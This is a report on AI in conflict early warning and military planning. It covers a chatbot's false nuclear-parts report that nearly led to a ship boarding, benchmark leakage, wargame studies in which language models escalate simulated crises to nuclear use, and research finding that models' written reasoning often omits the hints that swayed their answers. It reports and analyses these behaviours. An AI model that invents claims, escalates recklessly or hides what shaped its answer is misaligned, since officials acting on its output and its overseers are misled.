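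Nuclear weapons parts, like new wars, are rare, so a large share of reports of them can be false. Suppose that one in 1,000 suspicious ships carries such parts, and that a chatbot always detects them but also wrongly reports them on one in 1,000 harmless ships. About half of its reports would be false. A report from the chatbot would not be enough on its own to justify a boarding, even though the chatbot is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless ships.

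CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the ship's destination is also unclear. The published accounts do not identify the chatbot or explain what prompted the closer look, and they leave open whether the chatbot misread a real entry in the documents or invented the nuclear link. A misreading is plausible, since many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps, have both civilian and nuclear uses. Attaching the source passage to the claim would probably have exposed an invention quickly, but anyone who was not an expert on nuclear equipment might still have missed a misread technical entry.

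The articles about the incident all draw on CNN's report and its four sources, so they don't independently confirm it. According to Schuler, neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific gave CNN a comment. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to a news agency.

Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate both this incident and the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they also ask whether there have been other serious failures that the public has not heard about. The senators cited press reports and offered no new evidence about the ship. Neither Hegseth nor Clayton appears to have answered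 publicly.

The senators wanted standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Nobody could meet that standard if it were taken literally, and reports written without AI contain errors too. A more practical rule would require extra checking when a claim is unlikely or when someone might use force because of it. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the US military had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes. Different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, although the Pentagon's general principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable.

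Some senior officers had already called for care. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (May 2026) features Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command.

The case shows that a single wrong answer can pass through several steps of a warning process and nearly cause a military operation. Nobody has published error rates for analysts with or without chatbots, so the case is not evidence that those who use them make more mistakes.

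### Why old questions inflate a model's score

Analysts can also ask a language model for a probability, such as the chance that two countries will exchange strikes before the end of June. Statistical conflict models need a table of past cases that records the same features for each, but a language model can take a question in ordinary words, search the news and give a forecast. This makes it useful for one-off events that no dataset covers.

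Language models are harder to test than statistical models because developers cannot easily hold back recent years of data. Their training data includes news, reference works and books, many of them written with hindsight, and it is hard to remove every trace of how an event turned out. If a model's training data runs to the end of 2025, a question about a coup in March 2025 may test its recall rather than its ability to forecast. Researchers call this problem contamination or leakage.

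A model can outrank a better human forecaster if its training data contains the outcomes of even a modest share of the test questions. Suppose the model's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.20 on questions whose outcomes are not in its training data, and the human's is 0.18. If a test of 100 old questions includes 20 whose outcomes are in the training data, and the model answers those almost perfectly, its average falls to about 0.16 (0.8 × 0.20) and it appears to beat the human.

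A search tool can also reveal to a model the outcome it is being tested on. A web page published before an election may since have been updated to name the winner. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, against a median of 0.111 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It also reports that, by the developers' own count, leakage affected 1.65 per cent of the search results.

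Even so few leaks could explain the system's small lead, because answering just 3 per cent of the questions perfectly would account for the difference between 0.111 and 0.108. Leaks could affect a larger share of questions than of search results, since a forecast may use many results. With ten results per question, and leaks spread at random, about 15 per cent of questions would include at least one affected result, although not every leak gives away the answer. The developers also tested the system on future events, but only on 64 prediction markets in August 2025, too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

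Contamination also limits the SCSP and CETaS proposal to test models on famous surprises such as Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such a test could work for a model trained only on data from before the event, but it would reveal little about a commercial language model, whose training data contains many accounts of both attacks. Changing the names and dates might not help, since the pattern of events could still be recognisable.

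### Language models against expert forecasters

The safest solution is to ask only about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this continuously. According to the research group Epoch AI, it uses two kinds of questions. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly updated sources such as ACLED's conflict records, economic statistics and share prices.

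In the original *ForecastBench* study (2024), expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions. The gap then narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* compared Brier scores, where lower is better, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that scored 0.117, and a version of Grok 4.20 that scored 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters still led by 0.017 points, which models would take about a year to close at that rate. The institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

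Parity with superforecasters came a few months earlier than the central estimate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, the leader, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41 per cent of the time. These values are too high to establish a difference, but they do not prove that there is none.

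Cassi's system resembles how an analyst drafts a report. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is irrelevant or old. Several models then make forecasts, and another examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary list that uses only dataset questions. The institute pointed out that these questions favour software because they reward looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates. Market questions more often require judgement about a new situation. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too.

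The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and its first group of superforecasters answered none of the questions that the newest models have answered. The institute therefore adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions, but this adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed record of past human performance. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn of 2026.

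Dominus (2026) pointed out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives participants the current market price with each market question, so a system could do well by copying it. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 scored worse than the price they received. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because, at the usual 5 per cent level, luck alone could make about 26 of 527 look significant. The Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their similar scores on market questions may therefore reflect the market's skill as much as their own.

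Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best AI systems in July 2026 at about 31 on a scale used by the forecasting site Metaculus, slightly below the 36 that top professionals score. The figure of 31 is a projection that extends the trend for ordinary models and adds nine months of progress for specialised forecasting software.

These results suggest that by mid-2026 the best AI systems were roughly as good as expert forecasters on questions that someone else had written. Since the systems keep improving and the human baseline stays the same, they may well be ahead by now. Either way, a forecast that costs almost nothing and is about as good as an expert panel's is useful to a warning service, particularly for countries that no panel covers.

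### Can they predict a flashpoint?

In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Language models were still well behind superforecasters then. The new results weaken the finding as a conclusion about AI forecasting in general, but they don't overturn it for the sudden outbreak of a war.

One reason is that, as in the VIEWS contest, a good average can hide failures on rare events. Suppose five questions in a test of 1,000 are about wars that do break out. A model that gave each of the five a 2 per cent chance would lose 0.96 points on each, while one that gave them 50 per cent would lose 0.25. If the two models did equally well on the other questions, their average scores would differ by less than 0.004. That is less than a quarter of the 0.017 points that separated superforecasters from the best model in the earlier comparison,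 even though the second model would be far more useful to a foreign ministry.

ForecastBench includes conflict questions based on ACLED data. But its overall score combines them with questions about share prices and economic statistics, so a high rank is not direct evidence of skill at forecasting conflict.

Someone also has to think of the question. Asking a forecaster whether Russia will invade Ukraine by a certain date already gives part of the warning, because the question draws attention to the danger. Thomas Schelling's "poverty of expectations" is a failure to think of such questions. Language models might help with this in a way that ForecastBench does not measure. Software could write and answer ten questions about each of 190 countries every week, including countries that no analyst has time for, and flag any forecast that rises sharply. With 1,900 forecasts a week, even a 1 per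 cent rate of mistaken flags would send analysts 19 false leads.

Fortune's account of Rhombus Power's claim about the invasion of Ukraine also looks somewhat more specific than others. Fortune reported that the firm used generative AI to predict a full-scale invasion with 80 per cent certainty, four months in advance. That would place the forecast in late October 2021, before the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened its public question in December. If the date and figure are right, the forecast was impressive, but Fortune's account doesn't include the firm's other forecasts from that time.

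Forecasting tests also score only the probability, not the explanation that comes with it. A model can give a sensible 7 per cent chance of war and support it with a troop movement that never happened. Such mistakes may have little effect on the average score over hundreds of questions, but in a report about one ship or one brigade, a commander may act on the invented detail. An agency therefore cannot use a model's forecasting record as evidence that the model's drafts are accurate, and has to measure the two separately.

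## Simulated scenarios for strategic planning

Once a government suspects a threat, its planners must work out how it might develop and how they could respond. They have long used written scenarios and wargames, in which people play opposing sides and make decisions in turns. Language models can now list possible developments, play one or more sides and draft plans. But in experiments since 2024, some models have readily escalated simulated crises, occasionally as far as nuclear war.

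### Listing what could happen next

In an invented example, the president of an unstable country dies without an agreed successor. A planner gives a language model a summary of the country's politics and armed forces and asks for 40 ways the next three months could go. The planner deletes duplicates and impossible cases, then sorts the rest into groups, such as an orderly succession, a coup, a split in the army and a foreign invasion. For each group, the planner asks what outsiders would notice first. If a split in the army would probably begin with officers refusing transfers, analysts can watch for reports of that.

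The number of scenarios that involve an event does not measure how likely that event is. If 20 of the 40 involve a coup, this may only be because coups are common in the model's training data, or because the planner hinted at one in the summary.

Asking a model the same question many times can bring out unlikely developments. If a naval blockade appears in 2 per cent of a model's answers, there is an 87 per cent chance that it will appear at least once in 100 answers. Repetition does not help with developments that never appear in the model's answers. The same limit would apply to the SCSP and CETaS plan to run one large simulation thousands of times.

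*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a more elaborate version of this approach. It examines American nuclear strategy in a 2030 crisis over Taiwan and in a 2035 conflict between the United States, China and Russia. The model receives a prepared collection of military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames.

### Playing the adversary

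In a wargame, a model playing the adversary can react to what the planner's own side does, unlike a list of scenarios. The designers first write a profile of the adversary's goals and limits. Each turn, the model receives the current situation and chooses a move. An adjudicator, either a person or another model, then decides the outcome.

The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which human players from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russia. The designers assigned weights to Russia's strategic priorities, the influence of its institutions and its limits on escalation, then let the model choose its own moves. The institute concluded that AI can sustain effective adversary behaviour and put pressure on human decision-makers. This makes AI useful for training, but it is not evidence that the real Russian government would act the same way.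 A strategy that beats the AI may work only because of a flaw in the assigned weights.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, emphasises a further problem, which is adjudication. When language models play the sides and also judge the results, their text determines both what each side attempts and what happens in the game. For example, the model playing the adversary might order a cyberattack on a power grid, and the adjudicating model might write that a city loses power for a week. Both sides would then plan around the blackout, even though nobody had calculated whether the attack would work.

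### COA-GPT, step by step

Military planners call each possible plan for an operation a course of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, described a system for drafting them, which they built at the US Army's research laboratory. It plans a single battle, a much narrower task than managing a political crisis. It works as follows:

1. The commander enters the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and position of every friendly and hostile unit. One version also accepts a map image.
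2. The software passes this to a version of GPT-4, along with fixed instructions and short extracts from military doctrine, such as the main forms of attack and defence.
3. Within seconds, the model produces one or more plans. Each has a name, an explanation of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. A unit can move to a place and fight any enemies on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
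4. The software draws the plan on a map. The commander asks for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the plan.
5. Once the commander approves a plan, the software runs it several times in a simulator and reports a score and the losses on each side.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units. It earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each of its own units that retreated across a bridge or died. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times.

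Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. The researchers then gave two rounds of feedback. In the first, they directed both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. In the second, they sent the scout to one of the bridges and split most of the remaining units into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. Scores rose, and the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average.

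However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other systems or the expert did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because it gave orders only at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle. The scoring also does little to discourage losses. Sacrificing five units to destroy five enemy units leaves the score unchanged, though few commanders would be indifferent to that exchange.

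The 50 runs per version are also effectively a sample of only five plans, because the game is mostly deterministic and running a plan ten times reveals little more than running it once. The enemy held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, so the test did not measure how a plan copes with an opponent who adapts. The second round of feedback contained much of a plan, so part of the final score reflects the work of the people who wrote that feedback.

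Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, uses COA-GPT as a case study to warn against trusting simulated scores too much. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units exaggerated their counts to please their superiors. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. A tool that ranks plans by simulated score could repeat that mistake if the score leaves out something important, such as whether the enemy is willing to keep fighting.

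### Language models in simulated crises

COA-GPT's planners had already decided to fight. Other researchers have tested whether language models would start or escalate a conflict.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated a world of eight nations. In each run, one of five models controlled all eight: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat or GPT-4-Base. The runs lasted 14 turns and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated even from the neutral start. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

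*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, a policy brief by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), reports that GPT-4-Base was the most escalatory and least predictable model. It was the only one not trained with human feedback, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Governments are unlikely to deploy a model without that training.

An action that is rarely chosen can still occur in many runs of a long simulation. Eight nations taking up to three actions a turn for 14 turns can make 336 choices, not counting messages. If each choice had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a nuclear strike, about 29 per cent of runs would include at least one strike.

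That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the same game, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. The players advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They made decisions in two rounds, with 21 possible actions in all. Before the second round, an AI-enabled US weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

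GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. In the first round, all three models favoured holding fire unless fired upon more than the experts did, but they were more likely to turn aggressive after a restrained start. Human teams that had chosen de-escalatory actions in the first round chose aggressive ones in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The human figure has a wide error range, from 50 to 78 per cent, so the difference from GPT-4 could be due to chance.

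In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

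By Payne's count, 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefield use, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents turned a lesser attack or threat into a full strike. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

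Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect.

GPT-5.2's opponents also failed to predict the change in its behaviour, which resembles a failure of early warning. In one game, GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns. Gemini relied on that record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but still predicted only a threat. A long record of restraint made the attack harder to predict, much as exercises disguised Egypt's preparations in 1973.

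| | Eight nations | Taiwan Strait | Nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat, GPT-4-Base | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Runs | 14 turns each, from three starting scenarios | 80 games per set-up | 21 games, 329 turns |
| Choices | 27 | 21 | 30 |
| Human comparison | None | 48 expert teams | None |
| Escalation | Some in all five models, nuclear use rare | Aggressive after a restrained start: 73–86%, humans 65% | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |

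Stanford's Hoover Institution also runs crisis games about AI, but one that attracted attention in 2026 had human players. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes taking part in autumn 2025. The scenario was set in May 2026, and participants played Chinese commanders deciding whether to switch on an AI system to defend their ships. All the groups insisted that a human give the order to fire, and kept to this as the crisis worsened. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed US soldiers. Because the players were human, the game offers some evidence of how people treat an AI weapon, but not of how often language models escalate. Keating reports, without giving figures, that the game's director, Jacquelyn Schneider, found results similar to Payne's when chatbots played her games.

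### What the escalation rates show

The 95 per cent figure counts games in which at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. If each side is counted separately, the share is about three quarters. The figure may include games in which no weapon exploded, because a model could go straight to threatening strategic strikes, which ranks above tactical use on Payne's scale. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games and pushed some actions higher on the scale than the models intended. Two other accounts, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) and *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), apply the 95 per cent to nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats. In Payne's paper, at least one side signalled in this way in every game.

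Small changes to the instructions can also change the results. Lamparth and colleagues ran the game with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Including these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, despite the goal of avoiding escalation. In Payne's games, the instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. A model that acts boldly after reading this may only be playing the role it was given.

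In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected their AI players to escalate a border dispute between two nuclear powers, but the players avoided war. League and Dawson then raised the stakes, partly by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They argue that nobody yet knows where the escalation in such games comes from. According to Keating, other researchers have found that suitable prompts make models suggest less escalatory options. An escalation rate therefore depends on the model, its instructions and the rules of the game, and a planner cannot assume it will hold in a different set-up.

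The models playing these games also have nothing real to lose. Neither do people in wargames, but they can imagine the victims and may worry about their own reputations. Lamparth and colleagues cite research from before language models which found that computer-assisted wargames led to more nuclear use. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but also that the world may have been lucky and human restraint may be weaker than it looks. Without human players in the same games, it is impossible to tell from the results which explanation is right.

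Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the older results are weaker evidence about current systems. But the problem may not have gone away. Among Lamparth's three models, the newest matched the experts on the fewest actions, and Payne's much more capable models still used nuclear weapons readily. An agency would have to test the model it uses, with its own instructions, and repeat the test after each update.

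### Exploring options and recommending one

Planners who use these tools can reply, in the words of the RUSI article, "The goal is not prediction. It is exploration." If one run in 50 reveals a danger that nobody had considered, such as an ally closing its airspace, the planners can prepare for it, and they lose only the time spent reading the other 49. Payne likewise argues that models could play thousands of games that would be too expensive or unethical to run with people, provided researchers first establish where the models reason like humans and where they do not.

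This is a good argument when planners can judge an idea separately from the game that produced it. They can call the ally's embassy, read the basing agreement and decide whether a closure is plausible, so the model's habits matter little. But a claim that plan B is best because it won 70 per cent of simulated games depends entirely on the game. To rely on it, planners would need evidence that the simulated adversary acts like the real one and that the score measures what they care about. None of these experiments provides that evidence for a real crisis.

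Exploration is useful only if the runs differ in ways that matter. In Lamparth's study, the simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and the researchers described their discussions as a "farcical harmony". Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. Fifty runs with such players could amount to one opinion repeated 50 times. Newer models may play roles more convincingly, but planners should check this before they treat many runs as a wide search.

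The lack of concessions in Payne's games, even though the menu offered them, is a similar warning. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Planners who relied on games like Payne's to see how a crisis could end might never come across a settlement like that. They could instruct a model to play a leader who offers one, but they would first have to notice that the models weren't making concessions.

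Matlin goes further and argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the game is safe for that purpose. The dangers Matlin lists include a failure of strategic imagination, which exploration is meant to prevent, and "decision laundering", which could occur if officials presented a choice as the result of a neutral simulation. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to look for faults in AI systems that influence decisions. That limit seems too strict for games that only produce ideas planners can check themselves, but reasonable for any game whose results they would use to choose a plan.

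The two uses are hard to keep apart in practice. COA-GPT can generate several plans for a commander to compare, but it also scores each finished plan, and a tired staff may simply take the highest-scoring one. Rivera and colleagues warned that people who come to rely on an AI adviser may carry out its proposals with little thought, which would effectively leave the decisions to the AI. Planners could reduce this risk by writing down their own options before they see the model's, and by looking at scores and win rates only after they have discussed each option.

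## What transparency requires and whether it helps

Critics of AI-supported warning want people to be able to see how a system reached its result, which they usually call transparency. The term covers several demands. War on the Rocks quotes a commentator who wants decision-makers to understand an AI's data, where the data came from and the logic of its algorithms. A system can meet one of these demands but not the others, and the people who handle a warning do not all need the same information.

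### Four kinds of transparency

Provenance is the record of the sources and processing steps behind a statement. If a draft reports that a brigade has moved, its provenance should let a reader open the original report, check the date and see whether two reports come from the same phone call.

A model is transparent if users can trace how its inputs lead to its output. They can do this with a small decision tree but not directly with a neural network that contains a million adjustable numbers, so developers use other software to summarise what the network does.

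Stated uncertainty means that a forecast comes with a probability or a range, along with information about how well earlier forecasts matched events.

An operator can also keep records, such as dated copies of every forecast, test results and a log of changes to the model, so that outside auditors can check its claims.

The strike on Minab involved a failure of provenance, which a date on the database entry might have exposed without anyone needing to understand an algorithm. Rhombus Power's reported forecast of the invasion of Ukraine is hard to audit because outsiders cannot compare it with the firm's other forecasts. Conflictology, the simple rule that did well in the VIEWS contest, is fully transparent but can never warn of a new war in a peaceful country.

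| | Analyst | Commander | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Source passages, dates, shared origins | Whether the main claim rests on one source | A sample of warnings, traced back to the raw reports |
| Workings | Which inputs moved the forecast | The main reasons, and what the model left out | Code, training data, version history |
| Uncertainty | Probability, range, gaps in the data | Probability, and how often such warnings have been right | Stated probabilities compared with outcomes |
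| Documents for audit | Past forecasts for the same country | The result of the latest audit | Every forecast, including the failures |

Analysts benefit most from knowing where a claim came from, because checking it usually means reading the source. Knowing which inputs raised the forecast also helps them avoid counting the same evidence twice.

A commander has less time and cannot inspect a model. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* argues that commanders still need systems they can understand, because the law requires them to weigh an attack's expected civilian harm against its military advantage. That advantage depends on a wider strategy that software may not account for, and Germany's official view is that it cannot be calculated in the abstract. An official who receives a war warning also needs to understand the system behind it. If the model did not include the peace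 talks that resumed yesterday, the official must know this to take the talks into account.

An auditor needs far more material but can work slowly. It matters most that the material is complete, because an operator that chooses which forecasts to show can make almost any system look good.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Analysts often ask how much each input contributed to a forecast. A common way to answer this is to calculate Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among people who earned it together. In forecasting, the inputs take the place of the people.

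Suppose a model puts a district's risk of violence at 2 per cent with neither past violence nor drought, 10 per cent with past violence alone, 4 per cent with drought alone and 16 per cent with both. The district has both, so the 14-point increase from 2 to 16 has to be divided between the two factors.

How much each factor adds depends on which one enters the calculation first. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

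| Order | Past violence adds | Drought adds |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, then drought | 8 points (2 to 10) | 6 points (10 to 16) |
| Drought, then violence | 12 points (4 to 16) | 2 points (2 to 4) |
| Average | 10 points | 4 points |

Past violence gets 10 points and drought gets 4. Alone, past violence would add 8 points and drought would add 2. The model adds another 4 points of risk when both are present, and the method splits these equally between them.

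For any number of inputs n, the value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the forecast when the model has only those inputs. The last bracket is the change in the forecast when i is added. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The sum runs over every possible S.

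With 20 inputs there are about a million sets, and with 30 about a billion. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

Developers must also decide what "without drought" means, because most models cannot run with an input missing. They might substitute average rainfall, or the rainfall of a typical peaceful district. This choice should depend on the user's question. Suppose the district already had a history of violence last month and only the drought is new. Drought then accounts for the forecast's entire 6-point rise, from 10 to 16 per cent. An official who asks why the risk went up should be told that drought is the reason, even though drought gets only 4 of the 14 points in the table.

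Overlapping inputs can distort the division further. Suppose the developers add soil moisture to the model, and it carries exactly the same information about drought as rainfall does. The forecast stays at 16 per cent, but rainfall and soil moisture now get about 1.7 points each, and past violence rises from 10 points to 10.7. Drought appears to matter less, although nothing in the district has changed.

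### Why the points do not explain wars

A Shapley value describes how a model uses its inputs, not what causes violence, so the 4 points for drought do not mean that trucking in water would lower the real risk by 4 points. The true effect of drought could be larger, if an earlier drought helped cause the past violence credited with the other 10 points. It could also be close to zero, if drought is common in districts with weak governments and that weakness leads to the fighting.

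Mueller and Rauh found that newspaper stories about trade and the economy became less common before violence broke out in long-peaceful countries. A breakdown of their forecasts could therefore attribute several points of a country's predicted risk to a lack of trade news, even though publishing more of it would not be a sensible way to prevent a war.

The breakdown still helps analysts find faults in a model. If most of a district's rise in risk comes from the number of reported clashes, and an aid agency has just paid for more local reporters there, an analyst has good reason to suspect that only the reporting has changed. A breakdown can also show that a model depends on a dataset that nobody has updated for a year. These checks require only an accurate account of what the model did.

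### Models that are easier to follow

Some developers try to build a model that users can follow from the start, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, a December 2025 paper by Stefano Iacus and three co-authors, describes one such model. For each country, the model starts with 123 inputs covering past violence, climate, population, the economy and geography. It multiplies each input by a number, called a gate, before passing it to the rest of the model. Training pushes the gates of unhelpful inputs towards zero, so a user can see which inputs the model relies on.

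Two tests give more detail about the inputs with the largest gates. One closes an input's gate and measures how much the forecast error changes. The other raises the input's value by 10 per cent and measures how much the forecast changes.

The gates, however, feed into a neural network with almost 900,000 adjustable numbers, which combines about four years of monthly data. Users can see what enters the network and test how it responds, but they cannot follow its calculations. The model is easier to examine than HydraNet but much harder than a small decision tree.

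This openness did not seem to reduce accuracy. In a test on August 2024 to July 2025, the model's typical error for a country one month ahead was 105 deaths, against 282 for VIEWS. At 12 months it was 278, against 505. The measure gives large errors extra weight, so it mostly reflects a few very deadly wars. Each horizon's result also seems to come from a single month. For grid cells, the model usually did better than VIEWS too, but VIEWS was very slightly ahead at seven and eight months. The paper nonetheless concludes that DynAttn had the lowest error at every horizon.

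Some of the explanations are odd. In Russia, Sudan and Israel, the model relied mainly on past deaths, as one would expect. For Ukraine, its forecast was most sensitive to life expectancy at birth, and for Mexico and Rwanda to how efficiently industry used water four years earlier. These annual figures change slowly, and the model may have used them as a substitute for a long-term trend. An analyst who sees this can treat the forecast with more caution, which is a benefit of transparency, but anyone who took the explanation as an account of the war in Ukraine would be misled.

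Iacus and colleagues warn several times that a useful predictor need not be a cause. Yet they also call climate stress a "primary driver" of deaths in the Sahel, based only on gate values. They seem to misread a chart as well. They report that leaving out certain inputs for Rwanda would raise the error by 40 per cent, but the chart shows each input's effect as a share of the largest effect for that country. If the people who built a model can make such mistakes, a busy official probably will too.

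The model also gives analysts the least explanation in peaceful countries, where a warning of a new war would be most valuable. The team trained it separately for each country, so it cannot apply what it learned from an outbreak in one country to another. In a large group of countries, nearly all the gates were close to zero, and the paper concludes that the available data did not predict deaths there.

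Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the United Nations University, proposes a different approach, rough set theory, in the university's *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026). The method sorts cases by their observable features into those that certainly belong to a category, those that certainly do not, and a boundary region in between. If violence followed in every past district where troops arrived and talks collapsed, a new district with both features would go into the first group. If violence followed in only some of the districts where troops arrived but talks continued, a new district like them would go into the boundary region. This produces rules in ordinary language that a diplomat can read and dispute.

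Marwala considers the boundary region the most important output, because it shows where uncertainty is concentrated. But wars are so rare that peace has usually followed almost any combination of warning signs, so nearly every worrying case might fall in that region. An official could not then use the method to distinguish a 2 per cent risk from a 45 per cent one, though the official might watch a border in one case and mobilise an army in the other. Marwala would combine such rules with more powerful models, which could supply the probabilities, but the article includes no test of the combination.

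### When a language model explains itself

A language model can generate a fluent explanation of its forecast, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the forecast. The same is true of the reasoning that many recent models generate before they answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

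Later that year, researchers at the evaluation group METR used hints that were too complicated for a model to use without working through them in writing. The models' written reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. So written reasoning may be a fairly good guide to how a model reached its answer when the problem requires many steps, but a poor one when something simple influenced the answer. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may score differently.

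Simple influences, such as the wording of a question, are a serious concern for a warning service. An analyst who asks "How soon will the 4th Brigade attack?" implies that it will. The model might adopt that assumption and then justify its answer with troop movements and fuel deliveries, without mentioning the wording of the question.

An analyst can test a model's stated reason for a forecast by removing the evidence it cites. If a model gives a 60 per cent chance of an attack and cites a report about fuel trucks as decisive, the analyst can delete the report and ask again. If the answer stays near 60 per cent, the report was probably not decisive. The analyst should run each version several times, because the answers vary, and remove other reports that repeat the same claim. The test takes minutes and requires no access to the model's internals.

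### Whether officers accept advice they can examine

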